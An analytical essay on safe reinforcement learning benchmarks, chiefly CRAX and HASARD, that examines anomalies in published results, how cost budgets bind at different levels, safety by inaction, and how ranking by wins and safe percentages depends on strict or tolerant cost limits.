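One published Level 1 reward is two and a half times what an agent should receive for reaching the bottom. PPOCost earned this reward, 609.7, with a weight of 0.1 in the test of fixed cost weights. On all six tasks, this weight gave a higher reward than unconstrained PPO's main result, so the test may have used different settings from the main runs. The discussion of the test doesn't explain the difference.

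Like Precipice Plunge, Detonator's Dilemma is a HASARD task that offers more reward at higher levels. It rewards the agent for blowing up barrels, and the number of barrels rises from 10 to 15 to 20. PPOCost's reward rose from 27.6 to 40.4 to 50.0, while PPOPID's fell from 26.5 to about 20.5.

In Remedy Rush, PPO earned 50.8 at Level 1 and 53.2 at Level 3, even though cutting the initial health vials from 30 to 10 should make the task harder. The initial number of vials probably has little effect on the total because a vial is worth only 1 point, compared with 3 for a stimpack and 6 for a medikit, and a new stimpack or medikit appears whenever the agent takes one. PPOPID's reward fell from 38.2 to 13.5, so the higher level mainly made the constraint harder to satisfy.

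### Point Goal: an unexplained reversal

In CRAX's Point Goal, five algorithms earned less reward at each higher level. The other three almost doubled their reward at Level 2, and it dropped slightly from there at Level 3. The reward formula doesn't explain the increase at Level 2.

| Point Goal reward | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 30.0 | 25.7 |
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 23.5 | 14.8 |
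| PPOLag | 34.3 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| PPOPID | 34.0 | 25.6 | 8.6 |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 18.9 | 12.1 |
| PPOSauté | 33.9 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 73.3 | 63.6 |

The appendix gives these results without comment. If they are correct, FOCOPS earned more than twice as much reward as PPO at Level 2 while keeping its cost at 24.6, and PPO missed a far better policy on a task where it did well at Level 1. To earn 73, a robot would also have to reach goals about twice as fast as at Level 1, even though the goals are smaller and solid hazards block the way.

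Safety doesn't explain which algorithms' rewards fell, because PPOSauté's reward didn't fall even though its cost at Level 2 was 127. The type of algorithm doesn't explain it either, because PPOSauté and P3O, whose rewards didn't fall, share PPO's basic update with several algorithms whose rewards did.

From Level 2 to Level 3, PPO lost 14 per cent of its reward, and the three unusual algorithms lost 13 or 14 per cent. If those three algorithms' rewards at the two higher levels were halved, FOCOPS's scores would be 37, 37 and 32, and the other two would also decline gently. Runs that counted reward at double the rate would produce this pattern, but that is a guess from the numbers, and the published settings don't mention such a difference. The number of goals reached per episode would settle the question, because the reward scale doesn't affect that count. Until then, the reversal is an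 anomaly and not evidence that Level 2 is easier for FOCOPS.

An earlier version of the CRAX results contains the same reversal, and its scores for Levels 2 and 3 are identical to the current ones. Comparing the versions does explain an odd result for Reacher Reach, where PPO's current cost is 84.8 with four hazards (Level 1), 74.1 with seven (Level 2) and 105.6 with ten (Level 3). An arm that ignores hazards should incur less cost when there are fewer of them. The earlier version gave 41.5 for Level 1, or about 10.4 per hazard, close to the 10.6 at both higher levels. The revision doubled the cost per hazard at Level 1 but left every figure for Levels 2 and 3 unchanged.

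In the current CRAX results, five of the eight algorithms scored higher with seven hazards than with four, whereas none did in the earlier version. FOCOPS, for example, scored 204.7, 177.5 and 125.4 on Levels 1 to 3 in the earlier version, but its Level 1 score is now 149.4. The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the levels are in the right order. The CRAX team probably repeated the Level 1 runs with different settings and kept the old runs for the other levels.

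### Proving the order without training

For some tasks, logic alone can establish the order of the levels. The levels of Humanoid Height differ only in how high the robot's centre of mass may be. A policy that stays within the cost budget under Level 3's 1.00-metre limit also stays within it under Level 2's 1.15-metre limit, and earns the same reward. The best safe reward therefore can't be higher at Level 3 than at Level 2.

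PPOPID, by contrast, earned a higher reward at Level 3 (2,658) than at Level 2 (1,087), with a cost of about 6 or less at both. If the runs differed only in the height limit, its Level 3 policies would have averaged the same reward at Level 2, at no greater cost, so the Level 2 runs failed to find better policies that were available. This could be due to chance, or the stricter limit at Level 3 could have pushed the agent towards a better way of moving.

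The same argument orders the speed limits of Humanoid Velocity by difficulty, but it only partly applies to Spider Lift. Level 1 bans the front-left and back-right feet from the ground. Level 2 bans the front-left, middle-right and back-left feet but allows the back-right, so a policy that is safe at Level 2 might be unsafe at Level 1. Level 3 bans all four corner feet, including both from Level 1, so it is at least as hard as Level 1. Experiments are needed to determine whether Level 2 falls between them in difficulty.

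One check is to run each trained policy on the other levels, which requires only evaluation episodes. If a policy trained at Level 3 does better at Level 2 than the policies trained there, the Level 2 score reflects poor learning.

### Difficulty depends on the algorithm

Spider Lift's levels are in the expected order for every algorithm that stayed within the budget, but the big drop comes at different points:

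| Spider Lift reward | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 16.6 | 13.6 | 0.1 |
| PPOPID | 15.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| CRPO | 9.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| FOCOPS | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Level 2 is only slightly harder than Level 1 for P3O, but nearly as hard as Level 3 for CRPO. FOCOPS fails even at Level 1. It isn't a weak algorithm in general, since it had the highest reward within the budget at all three levels of Point Push.

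The contrast is even sharper in HASARD, where one version of a method earned less reward at the easiest level than another version earned at the hardest. Tomilin and colleagues built some of the safe learning methods on TRPO, an older relative of PPO, and ran them at Level 1. On Armament Burden, the TRPO version of the PID method earned 0.36, while the PPO version, PPOPID, earned 8.99 at Level 1 and 2.78 at Level 3.

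Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the algorithm. CRAX's default settings come from a library, where they were tuned for walking robots without safety limits. One is the clip value, which limits PPO's policy changes. On Point Push at Level 1, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPOLag's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, with the cost still just under 25. Unconstrained PPO earned only 64.5 with the default clip value and more training. FOCOPS easily beats PPOLag on this task with the defaults, but PPOLag with the smaller clip value beats every FOCOPS result in the CRAX team's tests of settings.

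These results show that difficulty depends on the algorithm and its settings. The levels themselves may also favour one family of methods, though this has not been shown. CRAX aims Level 1 at current methods, and most of the methods it tests extend PPO. Its easy level could therefore suit features of PPO, such as learning only from recent experience. A different level might be easy for an algorithm that builds a model of the world and plans ahead. Researchers could test for this bias by choosing the levels again using another family of methods and checking whether the order of the levels changes.

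### Item response theory

Educational testing has a long-established way to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. It is called item response theory. In one common version, the probability that a student with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When θ equals b, the probability is one half. A large a means that the probability rises steeply around that point, so the question separates students just below it from students just above it.

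For a benchmark, an algorithm takes the place of the student, a level takes the place of the question, and a successful training run counts as a correct answer. Suppose Level 1 has b = −1, Level 3 has b = 1, and both have a = 1.5. The chances of success for three algorithms are then:

| Algorithm's ability | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 82% | 18% |
| θ = 2 | 99% | 82% |
| θ = 3 | 99.8% | 95% |

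If the discrimination of Level 3 were only 0.3, the first two algorithms would succeed there in 43 and 57 per cent of runs. The level would be just as difficult, but its results would distinguish the two algorithms much less clearly. This might happen if success depended mostly on luck, such as where the hazards landed.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo have applied item response theory to published scores on Atari video games, treating each game as a question and each learning system as a student. This method is harder to apply to safe learning benchmarks. CRAX has only eight algorithms, which is very few for estimating the difficulty of its 24 combinations of task and level. More seeds would give better estimates of each algorithm's success rate but would not add any new kinds of algorithm.

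The formula also assumes that a single ability describes each algorithm. If a is positive at every level, a more able algorithm has a better chance on all of them. FOCOPS violates this assumption because it leads on Point Push but fails on Spider Lift. A model could use separate abilities for navigation and walking, but that would add even more numbers to estimate from the same eight algorithms.

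### Floor and ceiling effects

In the example above, the algorithms with abilities of 2 and 3 are almost impossible to tell apart at Level 1, because both would be expected to succeed in nearly all of their 20 runs. At Level 3, they would be expected to succeed in about 16 and 19 runs, respectively. Statisticians call it a ceiling effect when a test is so easy that algorithms of different ability get nearly the same score. A floor effect is the same problem on a test that is too hard.

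Precipice Plunge has a ceiling at Level 1. PPO, TRPO and P3O all earned rewards between 242 and 244, presumably because they all reached the bottom. A better algorithm couldn't earn more there, though it could still reduce its cost. Spider Lift has a floor at Level 3, where every safe policy earned almost nothing. If the designers added a Level 4 and every safe algorithm scored zero, nobody could tell from the scores whether it was harder than Level 3.

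Very low scores can rise with more training. Craftax's *An open-world environment for training RL agents* reports results for a survival game that isn't designed to test safety. After one million steps, four algorithms scored 2.2 or 2.3 per cent of the maximum reward, so the game was too hard to distinguish them. After a billion steps, their scores ranged from 11.0 to 15.3 per cent, and PPO with a memory was clearly ahead. A level in a safe learning benchmark could likewise look impossible after 100 million steps and useful after 500 million, so a claim about its difficulty should include the amount of training.

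### Measures from theory

All of the experimental measures depend on somebody's trained agents. Theorists have tried to calculate difficulty from the Markov decision process itself.

Colosseum, a benchmark that Conserva and Rauber presented in 2022, measures the difficulty of small problems whose states a computer can list one by one. One of its measures is the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. When the diameter is large, an agent is likely to need many steps to explore. Another measure uses the difference in value between the best action and each alternative. When the differences are small, an agent needs more data to learn which action is best.

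Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan proposed the effective horizon in 2023. It is based on an agent that tries every sequence of actions a few steps ahead and judges where each one leads by acting randomly from then on. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps this agent must look ahead to identify the best next action. On 155 deterministic problems drawn from common benchmarks, this measure predicted the performance of PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, better than earlier theoretical bounds did. Deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the actions that look best under random play are in fact the best.

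The effective horizon may also explain why Precipice Plunge is easy for PPO. The agent is rewarded as soon as it steps over the edge, whatever it does next. In Armament Burden, the agent has to pick up a weapon and carry it back to the starting zone before it gets any reward, which it will seldom do by acting randomly. This explanation is informal, because nobody can list all the states of a Doom level to calculate the effective horizon exactly.

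Neither measure includes a cost budget. A researcher could subtract a weighted cost from the reward and calculate the difficulty of the resulting problem. But a Lagrangian method changes the weight throughout training, so the agent faces a series of problems that may differ in difficulty.

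## What the cost budget does at each level

A level determines what the agent's world looks like and which events count as unsafe. The cost budget determines how much unsafe behaviour a policy is allowed, so researchers need to know both the level and the budget to understand what an algorithm has to learn. CRAX uses a budget of 25 for every task at every level. HASARD uses a different budget for each task but keeps it the same across levels.

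The same budget can be strict on one task and lenient on another, and its meaning can also change between levels of one task. CRAX's episodes last 200 steps in Reacher Reach and 2,000 in Humanoid Velocity, so a budget of 25 allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in the first and 0.0125 in the second. The costs also measure different things, such as how far a foot goes into a hazard or whether the robot is speeding.

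### Where the budget binds

A budget is binding if an agent that maximises reward alone would break it. Unconstrained PPO gives a rough test of this. The table shows PPO's cost in CRAX, followed in brackets by the budget of 25 as a percentage of that cost. A percentage above 100 means that PPO stayed within the budget without being constrained to.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Binds from |
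|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Height | 20.2 (124%) | 52.1 (48%) | 53.8 (46%) | Level 2 |
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 (167%) | 21.8 (115%) | 36.7 (68%) | Level 3 |
| Point Circle | 45.0 (56%) | 98.8 (25%) | 99.4 (25%) | Level 1 |
| Spider Lift | 59.5 (42%) | 59.1 (42%) | 135.9 (18%) | Level 1 |
| Reacher Reach | 84.8 (29%) | 74.1 (34%) | 105.6 (24%) | Level 1 |
| Point Goal | 100.4 (25%) | 97.3 (26%) | 192.7 (13%) | Level 1 |
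| Point Push | 227.7 (11%) | 368.1 (7%) | 461.3 (5%) | Level 1 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153.0 (2%) | 1,244.7 (2%) | 606.5 (4%) | Level 1 |

Tomilin and colleagues point out that the budget doesn't bind on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at Level 1, so algorithms differ only in reward there. By the same test, it doesn't bind on Walker Pathway at Level 2 either. PPO, which ignores cost, had the highest reward of any policy within the budget on Humanoid Height at Level 1 and Walker Pathway at Level 2.

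These levels are still useful as a control, much like Level 0 in Safety Gym. When the budget doesn't bind, a good safe learning algorithm should do about as well as PPO, and any lost reward comes from the safety method itself. The loss was sometimes large. On Walker Pathway at Level 1, PPO earned 8,262 and PPOLag 8,974, but PPOPID earned 4,633 and FOCOPS only 877. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, PPO earned 5,230 and PPOLag 2,793.

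The result for PPOLag on Humanoid Height is puzzling. PPOLag's penalty weight λ starts at zero and should rise only when cost exceeds the budget. Tomilin and colleagues found that the average episode cost of four safe learning algorithms, including PPOLag and PPOPID, never exceeded the budget on these two tasks during training. If λ had stayed at zero, PPOLag would have behaved almost exactly like PPO.

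One possible explanation is that CRAX's algorithms update their penalties by comparing the cost per step with the budget divided by the full episode length. On Walker Pathway, that limit is 25/2,000 = 0.0125. A robot that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 6 is well within the episode budget of 25, but its average cost per step is 0.03, more than twice the limit. The penalty would rise even though the policy counts as safe. Early falls could therefore make a budget bind during training when it doesn't bind in the final evaluation.

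The test also depends on how well the unconstrained agent learns, so a budget that doesn't bind for today's reference algorithm could bind for a better one. Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, on four Level 1 tasks. Without a constraint, SAC exceeded the budget on all four, including Humanoid Height. PPO may have stayed under the height limit in that task only because it hadn't learned the best way to move.

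A budget can also rule out an unsafe strategy without reducing the reward a safe agent can earn. In HASARD's Precipice Plunge at Level 1, PPO's jump to the bottom exceeds the budget of 50, but a safe agent can get just as deep by taking the stairs. The budget changes what the agent must learn, but V* − V_d is close to zero. At Level 3, which has no staircase, a careful agent loses most of the reward under the same budget.

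### Safety by inaction

An agent can also stay within a budget by hardly doing the task (safety by inaction). The clearest case in CRAX is Spider Lift at Level 3, where the six-legged robot incurs a cost whenever one of its four corner feet touches the ground.

| Spider Lift, Level 3 | Reward | Cost | Below 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.6 | 135.9 | no |
| PPOCost | 17.5 | 115.8 | no |
| PPOSauté | 17.0 | 107.2 | no |
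| PPOLag | 0.0 | 1.4 | yes |
| PPOPID | 0.0 | 1.6 | yes |
| P3O | 0.1 | 1.4 | yes |
| FOCOPS | 0.0 | 1.3 | yes |
| CRPO | 0.0 | 1.1 | yes |

Five of the eight algorithms count as safe, but none of the five learned to walk, and they used only 4 to 6 per cent of the cost budget.

The robots probably didn't earn these scores by standing still. A robot standing on all six feet breaks the rule with four of them at every step. An episode has at most 500 steps, so it can include at most 2,000 such contacts. Since PPO's cost was 135.9, each contact must cost at least 135.9/2,000 ≈ 0.068. A cost of 1.6 therefore means at most 23 contacts, or fewer than six steps with all four banned feet on the ground.

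More likely, the robots fell over almost immediately. CRAX ends the episode if the spider's torso drops below 0.2 metres or rises above 1 metre, and Spider Lift has no extra cost for falling. A robot that collapses at the start therefore stops incurring cost and earning reward. This fits the scores of zero, because the reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up.

Something similar may have happened on Walker Pathway, where a fall does add to the cost. FOCOPS and CRPO had costs between 6 and 7.5 at all three levels, although the largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 metres to 2. If most of their cost came from stepping in hazards, it should have risen as the gaps shrank. A single fall near the start of each episode would explain both the steady cost and the low rewards. A robot that falls in every episode can still count as safe if its cost stays within the budget of 25.

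Safer behaviour on Spider Lift Level 3 was possible without giving up all the reward. Suppose an agent chooses at random at the start of each episode, using PPOCost's policy one time in five and PPOLag's the rest of the time. Its average results would be

reward = 0.2 × 17.5 + 0.8 × 0.0 = 3.5

cost = 0.2 × 115.8 + 0.8 × 1.4 ≈ 24.3

This agent would satisfy the budget and easily outscore all five safe policies, so their scores don't show that the level is impossible within the budget. But it would be safe only on average, and it satisfies the budget only because the constraint applies to average cost. In every episode in which the robot walked, it would incur more than four times the budget.

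A high share of safe results at a hard level can therefore be a sign of caution or failure. PPOLag was the only algorithm to meet the budget on every CRAX task at Levels 2 and 3, but at Level 3 it earned 12 per cent of PPO's reward on Point Push and 9 per cent on Reacher Reach. It missed the budget on one Level 1 task, so its safety record improved as the tasks got harder. Of the four tracked algorithms, only FOCOPS never exceeded the budget while training on Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, but its final reward was 228, compared with PPOLag's 2,443.

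Low skill is harder to notice when an idle robot earns reward. Humanoid Height gives 1 point per step plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stays low and does nothing for 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000. At Level 2, PPOPID earned 1,087 and FOCOPS 1,244, so their robots may have made little more progress than those that scored zero on Spider Lift.

### Moving the budget

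Researchers can isolate the budget's effect by changing it while keeping the level fixed. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each budget, and its reward fell as the budget got tighter. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

The best possible policies must follow a similar pattern. Let V₁₅, V₂₅ and V₃₅ be the highest rewards available within the three budgets. An agent could toss a coin at the start of each episode and use the best policy for a budget of 15 or the best policy for 35. Its average cost would be at most 25, and its average reward would be halfway between the two. The best policy for a budget of 25 must do at least as well, so

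V₂₅ ≥ (V₁₅ + V₃₅) / 2

which means that

V₂₅ − V₁₅ ≥ V₃₅ − V₂₅

Each extra unit of cost budget adds as much reward as the last or less. An agent with a small budget uses it for the violations that bring the most reward, leaving less useful ones for when the budget grows. The formula doesn't guarantee this pattern for a learning algorithm, which might learn badly at one of the budgets. PPOLag's results suggest that it trades reward for safety sensibly.

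At the best solution, the penalty weight λ in a Lagrangian method equals the slope of this curve, which is the extra reward gained per unit of added budget. It is zero when more budget wouldn't increase the reward.

HASARD also tests PPOLag with different budgets and finds that stricter limits reduce reward. Its default budgets are meant to be moderately challenging while leaving some room for mistakes. The budget is the same at every level, but the reward an agent can gain from that room differs. In Precipice Plunge, ten more units of budget add almost no reward at Level 1, where the stairs are safe. For an agent dropping down rows of average height, they would add about 20 points at Level 2 and about 10 at Level 3.

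Changing the budget also changes where it binds. By the PPO test, a budget of 15 would bind on Humanoid Height at Level 1 and equal PPO's cost on Walker Pathway. A budget of 35 would barely bind on Walker Pathway even at Level 3, where PPO's cost was 36.7. Researchers can therefore make the safety problem harder without changing the task by lowering the budget instead of moving to a higher level.

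### When any violation brings a penalty

HASARD also has a version with hard constraints, which penalizes the agent for any violation. Agents trained this way earned almost no reward on most tasks, with the exception of Precipice Plunge.

Remedy Rush shows how such a penalty can stop exploration. Consider an agent at Level 1 that can't yet tell the 30 health vials, worth 1 point each, from the 40 harmful items. If it picks up items at random and pays a penalty P for each harmful one, its average gain per item is

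(30/70) × 1 − (40/70) × P

This is negative whenever P is greater than 0.75. At Level 3, with 10 vials and 80 harmful items, it is negative whenever P is greater than 0.125. In those cases, an agent does better by standing still, which earns zero. To make collecting worthwhile, the agent has to learn which items are safe, but it learns that by collecting them. If it stops collecting before then, its reward stays near zero.

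An ordinary budget allows this kind of learning. If an agent may pick up an average of five harmful items per episode, it can learn from about nine random pickups at Level 1 but only between five and six at Level 3, which also has fewer vials to find.

In Precipice Plunge, each step down the Level 1 staircase earns reward and is too short to do damage, so an agent can earn reward without a penalty even while its movement is clumsy. It can then gradually learn to walk further down. This probably explains the exception, and it suggests that a hard constraint is less of an obstacle when the first useful actions are also safe.

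In CRAX's tests of PPOSauté, which penalises an agent once its safety budget is used up, larger penalties lowered both cost and reward on Point Push at Level 1. A penalty of 1 gave a cost of 48.4 and a reward of 16.6. With a penalty of 5, the cost fell to 7.6 and the reward to −12.4, and with a penalty of 20, the cost was 4.5 and the reward −26.4. Some of the negative reward may come from the penalty being included in the reported score. On Reacher Reach, PPOSauté scored −135.3 with the largest penalty, although the task's own reward formula can't produce a negative score.

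### Scaling the budget

One way to make budgets more comparable is to set each one as a fixed fraction of the unconstrained agent's cost:

d = κ × C_PPO

Here C_PPO is PPO's average cost at that level, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With κ below 1, the budget always binds for PPO. These are the budgets for three CRAX tasks with κ = 0.25:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
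|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Height | 5.1 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Point Goal | 25.1 | 24.3 | 48.2 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 288 | 311 | 152 |

Humanoid Height would then test safety at Level 1, and agents on Humanoid Velocity would no longer have to keep cost 98 per cent below PPO's. CRAX already scales the speed limit in Humanoid Velocity in a similar way, but it does not scale its cost budgets.

This method's weakness is its dependence on PPO. The Level 3 budget for Humanoid Velocity is half the Level 2 budget mainly because PPO learned to run less well at Level 3. The revision of CRAX's results doubled PPO's Level 1 cost on Reacher Reach, so it would also have doubled the budget. Designers would need to measure the reference cost carefully once and then keep the resulting budgets fixed.

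A fraction can also be impossible to achieve if some cost is unavoidable. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker discuss agents that start in, or have to pass through, states where a violation may be inevitable. It is unclear how much to penalise such an agent. They limit the harm a learned policy causes compared with a default safe policy. A benchmark could borrow this idea by adding a minimum cost, C_min, to the formula:

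d = C_min + κ × (C_PPO − C_min)

Suppose a robot starts inside a hazard and can't leave without incurring a cost of 10 (C_min), while PPO incurs 30. With κ = 0.25, the simple formula gives a budget of 7.5, which no policy can meet. The second formula gives 15. The default safe policy's cost could be used to estimate C_min.

### Requiring a minimum reward

Scaling does little about safety by inaction, because an agent that falls over at once can satisfy almost any budget. A benchmark can deal with this by requiring some reward before it counts a policy as a safe success. For example, the policy might have to meet two conditions:

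C(π) ≤ d

V(π) ≥ V_idle + m × (V_PPO − V_idle)

V_idle is the reward for doing nothing useful, V_PPO is PPO's reward, and m is the required share of the difference between them. On Spider Lift, V_idle is about zero if idle robots collapse. With m = 0.2, the reward threshold is then about 3.4 at Levels 1 and 2 and about 3.1 at Level 3.

| Algorithms on Spider Lift, out of 8 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
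|---|---|---|---|
| Within the budget | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Within the budget and above the minimum reward | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The number of safe algorithms hardly changes between levels, but the number that are both safe and useful falls to zero.

Subtracting V_idle matters on tasks with a survival bonus. At Level 2 of Humanoid Height, 20 per cent of PPO's reward is 706, less than the 1,000 or so that a robot could earn by doing nothing. If V_idle is 1,000, the threshold becomes 1,506, and PPOPID and FOCOPS no longer pass.

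The choice of m is arbitrary, and a sharp threshold makes small differences in reward matter too much. The random mixture of PPOCost and PPOLag described earlier, which has a reward of 3.5, would also pass at Level 3. To rule out such policies, a benchmark needs to limit the cost of individual episodes as well as the average cost.

### Comparing whole reward-cost curves

Researchers can avoid relying on a single budget by training each algorithm with several budgets and plotting its reward against them. Take two invented algorithms, A and B:

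| Budget | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Reward of B | 16 | 18 | 19 |

A would rank first on a benchmark with a budget of 25, but B is much better when the limit is strict. If we join the points with straight lines and average the reward over budgets from 15 to 35, A scores 18 and B scores 17.75. The averages are almost equal, so the curves are more informative than either the averages or the ranking at 25.

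A curve can also reveal problems that a single result hides. If reward stops rising as the budget grows, the budget has probably stopped binding, or the algorithm can't use the extra budget. If reward stays close to V_idle at every budget, the algorithm hasn't learned the task. Researchers should also plot the cost each policy incurred, since an algorithm can exceed its budget or leave most of it unused.

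The main drawback is the amount of training, since CRAX's two-week evaluation would take up to ten weeks with five budgets. A smaller study could use a few budgets on the tasks where the choice of budget matters most. Sensible choices would include Humanoid Height at Level 1, where the default budget doesn't bind, and Spider Lift at Level 3, where the safe policies don't walk.

### Should a harder task have a looser limit?

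The main objection to scaled budgets is that real safety limits don't loosen when a task gets harder. A warehouse robot shouldn't be allowed twice as many collisions just because the warehouse is crowded. Under the 25 per cent rule, Point Goal's budget would nearly double between Levels 1 and 3. An algorithm could then still count as safe at Level 3 while causing much more of the behaviour the benchmark was meant to prevent.

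This objection is strong when the budget represents a real limit. Tomilin and colleagues give nuclear reactor control as an example of a field with no tolerance for error. If no algorithm can do useful work within such a limit, none of them is ready for the job, and raising the budget until one passes would hide that.

CRAX's budget of 25 applies to episodes of very different lengths, and a unit of cost can represent different behaviour at different levels. In Humanoid Height, for example, the same posture can incur no cost at Level 1 but incur cost at Level 3. The same budget therefore doesn't set the same safety standard at every level. A scaled budget is useful here for the narrower purpose of testing how well algorithms reduce cost when they all have to make a similar relative reduction.

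For a benchmark with no real-world limit to copy, a fixed budget with a minimum reward seems the better default. The fixed budget keeps the rule simple, and the minimum reward prevents a robot that collapses at the start from counting as a success. Scaled budgets work better in a separate test, with the actual costs printed next to the percentages so readers can see how much unsafe behaviour each budget allows.

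## How results from several levels become a ranking

CRAX's detailed results contain 192 pairs of reward and cost, one for each combination of eight algorithms, eight tasks and three levels. Tomilin and colleagues condense them into a number of wins and a safe percentage for each algorithm at each level. An algorithm wins a task if its reward is the highest among the algorithms whose cost is below 25. Its safe percentage is the share of tasks on which its cost is below 25, whatever its reward.

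| Algorithm | Wins at Levels 1, 2, 3 | Total wins | Safe % at Levels 1, 2, 3 | Average safe % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 62, 75, 75 | 71 |
| FOCOPS | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 75, 88, 88 | 83 |
| CRPO | 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 75, 62, 38 | 58 |
| PPOLag | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 88, 100, 100 | 96 |
| PPO | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 25, 12, 0 | 12 |
| PPOPID | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 100, 50, 88 | 79 |
| PPOCost | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 88, 38, 25 | 50 |
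| PPOSauté | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 38, 25, 12 | 25 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that P3O and FOCOPS are the strongest algorithms on CRAX, and that PPOLag is the safest but fails to reach high rewards.

FOCOPS won Point Circle at Level 3 with the sixth-highest reward (57.7) because its cost of 24.0 was within the limit of 25, while the five algorithms with higher rewards all exceeded it. PPO and PPOSauté earned more than 120, but their costs were close to 100. PPOCost earned 80.8 at a cost of 38.1, CRPO 67.4 at 25.3, and P3O 61.3 at 27.5. The limit rightly excludes PPO, which spent the whole episode out of bounds, but it also excludes CRPO for exceeding it by 0.3.

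### What a win leaves out

A win counts the same whatever its margin. One of P3O's three wins at Level 3 is on Spider Lift, where it scored 0.1 and the other safe algorithms scored 0.0, probably because all their robots collapsed. FOCOPS won Point Push at the same level with 40.8, while the next-best safe algorithm scored 5.9. Without the Spider Lift result, P3O would have two wins at Level 3 and FOCOPS three.

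Counting wins also hides bad results on other tasks. FOCOPS shares first place at Level 3 even though it earned at most a tenth of PPO's reward on half the tasks (Walker Pathway, Humanoid Velocity, Humanoid Height and Spider Lift).

An algorithm's number of wins depends on which others it is compared with. If we remove FOCOPS and CRPO, P3O's total rises from 8 to 11 and PPOLag's from 2 to 5. In the full comparison, PPO has as many wins as PPOLag despite ignoring cost, because the budget didn't bind on Humanoid Height at Level 1 or Walker Pathway at Level 2.

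The three levels of one task are also not independent tests, since an algorithm that does well on one kind of task can win at all three. Half of FOCOPS's six wins come from Point Push, which it won at every level, and three of P3O's eight come from Spider Lift.

### Near misses

PPOPID's safe percentage falls from 100 at Level 1 to 50 at Level 2, then rises to 88 at Level 3, but all five of its failures were only slightly over the cost limit of 25. The four at Level 2 had costs of 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5, and the one at Level 3 had a cost of 26.0. If the limit had a tolerance of 10 per cent, so that costs up to 27.5 counted as safe, PPOPID would be safe on every task at every level.

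| Safe results, out of 24 | Limit 25 | Limit 27.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 23 | 24 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 |
| PPOPID | 19 | 24 |
| P3O | 17 | 22 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 |
| PPOCost | 12 | 12 |
| PPOSauté | 6 | 6 |
| PPO | 3 | 3 |

The first five algorithms had 27 failures in total, and 21 of these were within the tolerance. The last three gain no safe results from the tolerance, because none of their failures had a cost below 33. CRPO's failures were usually slightly over the limit and PPOCost's were usually far over it, but the two look about equally safe under the strict limit, with 14 safe results for CRPO and 12 for PPOCost.

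The tolerance also changes who wins at Level 3:

| Wins at Level 3 | Limit 25 | Limit 26.25 (5%) | Limit 27.5 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| CRPO | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CRPO gains two wins from FOCOPS, Reacher Reach at a published cost of 25.0 and Point Circle at 25.3. FOCOPS then gains Point Goal from P3O when the limit reaches 26.6. With a 10 per cent tolerance, P3O has seven wins over all three levels, FOCOPS six and CRPO five.

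Chance alone can greatly change the safe percentage when algorithms aim for the cost limit. Suppose an algorithm's true average cost is exactly at the limit of 25 on four tasks and far below it on the other four. If random variation is equally likely to put each of the first four measured costs above or below the limit, the algorithm will score 75 per cent on average, but it will score 50 per cent one time in 16 and 100 per cent just as often.

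There is still a good case for a strict limit. Everyone knew the budget in advance, and a careful designer can aim for a cost of 22 and accept a lower reward. A tolerance would favour designers who left no such margin. It would also create a new borderline case, since P3O's published cost on Point Circle at Level 3 is 27.5, and designers who know about the tolerance could start aiming for that figure.

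One could also argue that uncertainty should count against an algorithm when safety matters. A benchmark could require the upper end of the cost's confidence interval to be below 25. On Point Goal at Level 1, where the interval is about 5 per cent either way, the measured cost would have to be below about 23.8. PPOCost would then rank first with a reward of 27.1, since every other algorithm had a cost of at least 24.8.

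It seems best to keep the strict limit, report any excess beside the result, and check whether the ranking changes with the tolerance. Here the order changes between 25 and 27.5, so the results don't support a firm ranking.

The HASARD paper treats near misses more leniently than CRAX does. Tomilin and colleagues write that PPOPID "consistently meets the constraints". HASARD's budgets are 50 for three tasks and 5 for the other three, and by a strict count PPOPID met them in only 9 of 18 cases, while P3O met them in 10. But PPOPID never exceeded a budget by more than 5 per cent, whereas P3O had a cost of 429 on Precipice Plunge at Level 3, more than eight times the budget. The description of PPOPID is therefore reasonable, but ranking by safe percentage would have put P3O ahead.

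### Different levels, different leaders

PPOLag and P3O tie for the most wins at Level 1, with two each. At Level 2, P3O leads with three and PPOLag has none. A researcher who tested only on Level 1 could reasonably choose PPOLag without knowing that it earns little reward on the harder levels.

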